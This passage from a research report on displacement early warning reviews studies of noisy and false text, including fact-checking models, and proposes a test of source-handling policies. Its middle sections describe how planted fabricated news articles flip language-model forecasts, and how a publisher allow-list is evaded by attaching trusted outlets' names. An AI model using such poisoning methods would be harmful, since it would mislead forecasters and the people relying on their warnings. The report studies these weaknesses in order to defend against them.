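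Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013), in *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, tested whether filtering tweets improves flu tracking. They trained classifiers on 11,990 labelled tweets to separate people who reported having flu from people who only talked about it. They built the system before the 2012–13 season, when Google Flu Trends made its largest errors. The filtered count had a correlation of 0.93 with official figures, against 0.75 for a count of flu keywords, and its average error was less than half as large. When the CDC issued a press release about flu in December, the keyword count jumped but the filtered count barely changed.

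Some of that advantage is uncertain. In the 13 weeks with the largest changes, the filtered count got the direction right in 11 (85 per cent) and the keyword count in six (46 per cent), but 13 weeks is a small sample. Any two series that rise and fall once in a winter will correlate, so Broniatowski and colleagues also compared changes in the series after removing the overall trend. The correlations were then 0.82 and 0.78, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Influenza-Like Illness Surveillance on Twitter through Automated Learning of Naïve Language* reports a similar gap, with correlations of 0.981 for tweets that matched a medical definition of flu-like illness and 0.899 for tweets that named flu, but the first series had been smoothed, which tends to raise a correlation.

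These results support deleting posts by people who have only read about Veldara. They are weaker evidence for deleting false posts, because talk of an attack may make people leave, whereas talking about flu doesn't give anyone flu. Neither study tested keeping the discarded posts as a separate series, which is what calibration would do.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of these policies is a study of automated fact-checking. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on 611 claims about which web pages disagreed. Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings were used to remove pages from low-credibility sources, to add a credibility score when choosing which paragraphs the model would read, or to describe each source to the model next to its text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

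| Treatment of sources | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the source | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Remove sources with low credibility | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Add credibility to the ranking | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Describe the source | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Removal made almost no difference, and weighting made the answers worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible source may not contain the most relevant evidence, and that a single score loses much of what a written description contains. Describing the source worked best. This resembles calibration because it keeps the text and interprets it in light of its origin. But the gains were small. Asking Llama to reason step by step, without any information about sources, raised its accuracy to 77.6 per cent. Adding the descriptions to that instruction raised it to 78.1 per cent, or three more correct answers. Answering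 "false" to every claim would have been right 79.5 per cent of the time, higher than either result.

All three models are old, and checking one claim is different from adding up thousands of reports. The weights also determined which paragraphs the model read, while a weight in Veldara's formula would determine how much each report counts. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) describes a simpler test, which multiplied each document's relevance by a reliability score for its type of source. The share of suitable documents among the top five rose from 48 to 72 per cent. The test used only 120 health documents, and their labels identified the weak sources, which is seldom possible with posts from a war.

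### Forecasting models given false news

Using language models to forecast events from news is closer to early warning. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent articles improved some forecasts but worsened others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours or to the latest report.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested defences against false articles, with 500 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. They used small open models and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. The table gives Brier scores for forecasts made with ordinary news, and lower scores are better. The last column takes the forecasts that were below 50 per cent with ordinary news and shows what share rose above 50 per cent when five false articles pushed them towards "yes".

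| Defence | Brier score | Forecasts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 74% |
| Allow-list, false articles from unlisted publishers | 0.248 | 14% |
| Allow-list, false articles under listed publishers' names | 0.248 | 77% |
| One forecast per article, then the median | 0.222 | 52% |

Even without false articles, about 12 per cent of forecasts flipped between runs. An allow-list of 2,000 publishers blocked all unlisted sources without reducing accuracy, but it failed once the false articles carried the names of listed outlets. The models' forecasts shifted just as far when the named publisher was an obscure website as when it was a major news agency. Warning systems therefore can't rely on source labels to make a model treat sources differently, at least with models of this kind.

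Making a separate forecast from each article improved accuracy even on ordinary news, because the model's forecasts had drifted towards "yes" when it read many articles together. But the baseline was poor. The same model scored 0.159 with no news, and giving every question a 15 per cent chance, the share that turned out "yes", would have scored 0.127. These models overreacted to any relevant text, so the improvement doesn't show how the policies would affect a forecast that already used news well.

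Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, ran similar tests with much stronger models, on questions about share prices, sport, politics and the economy. Adding one false article reversed 74 per cent of the forecasts that it contradicted. When the model first removed passages that it judged fabricated, this fell to 23 per cent, close to the rate at which forecasts reversed without the article. The filter caught 99.7 per cent of the false articles, but it also deleted 34 per cent of genuine passages and 47 per cent of genuine new articles, because a model cannot check events that happened after its training and so has difficulty telling a real surprise from an invented one.

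When asked about passages one at a time, four models flagged 98 per cent of the false ones and 46 per cent of the genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2. If one passage in 100 is false, such a filter deletes about 46 genuine passages for each false one. Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of average accuracy, but only 37 per cent of the confident forecasts remained confident and still favoured the same outcome. In a warning system, such a filter could prevent an alarm by deleting the first report of an attack on Veldara because its newness made it look false.

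The filter was also much weaker against partial falsehoods, removing only 35 per cent of genuine articles in which one fact had been changed. These altered articles reversed 32 per cent of opposing forecasts whether or not the filter was used. Another defence split the news archive into eight parts, made a forecast from each and took the median. It worked against a single false article but also reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third. If only one newspaper has a reporter in Veldara, its report of the attack may have little effect on the median.

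Both studies used articles written to mislead a forecast, which are probably rarer in displacement data than rumours, slanted reports and copies. Their results are good evidence about the drawbacks of removal and how sources can evade it, but they don't test calibration, because neither study fitted a coefficient for each source to past outcomes.

### A test that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare the policies on the same text, using the same forecasting model and the same counts of people who fled. It would need copies of the text saved each week, including everything a filter would delete, and counts from enumerators who don't rely on the press.

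After merging copies and deleting obvious spam for everyone, the researchers would compare six versions:

- no text, only past movements and other traditional data;
- all text, counted equally;
- text from sources above a fixed rating;
- all text, weighted by rating;
- a separate series for each class of source, with shrunken coefficients and a refit after every official count;
- all text minus a random selection of articles, as many as the rating rule removes.

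The comparison with random deletion matters because removing articles can change a forecast regardless of their quality. If removing low-rated sources works no better than removing articles at random, the ratings haven't helped.

Researchers should set the word lists, ratings and thresholds before they see the outcomes, then fit the models on some crises and test them on later ones in other countries. The test should include every district and week, even those without a crisis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions generated from news articles favour events that happened. A test built only from reported crises would have the same bias, and would make any policy that raises many alarms look better than it is.

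Each version should give a probability for every possible size of movement, as *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) does for conflict, so that versions score better when they state their uncertainty accurately. To compare alarms fairly, the researchers could set each version's threshold to produce the same number of alarms per year and count how many sudden flights each one catches. They should also score weeks with known false stories separately, because an average can hide their effect. In Zhang and Stadie's tests on share prices, a false article left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 52 per cent with the article and 48 per cent without it. But accuracy was 86 per cent when the article happened to point the right way and 15 per cent when it did not.

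The main obstacle to comparing calibration with removal is the small number of cases. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two combinations of the same forecasts need surprisingly different weights before a test can tell them apart. Suppose 15 per cent of sudden flights are caught only by calibration and 5 per cent only by removal. A test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would need about 155 sudden flights to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The yearly country forecasts had 52 crisis onsets in five years of testing, so collecting that many would take about 15 years. Districts supply more cases, but ten districts that empty during one offensive share a cause, so they count as closer to one independent case than to ten.

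The Georgetown team's reason for keeping misinformation needs a separate test, because a false claim could improve a forecast without influencing anyone, as the broadcaster's claim does in the example. Enumerators could ask newly displaced families what they had heard before they left, whether they believed it and whether it affected when they left. They would also have to ask families who heard the same claim but stayed, since otherwise a rumour that everyone heard would look like a cause of flight.
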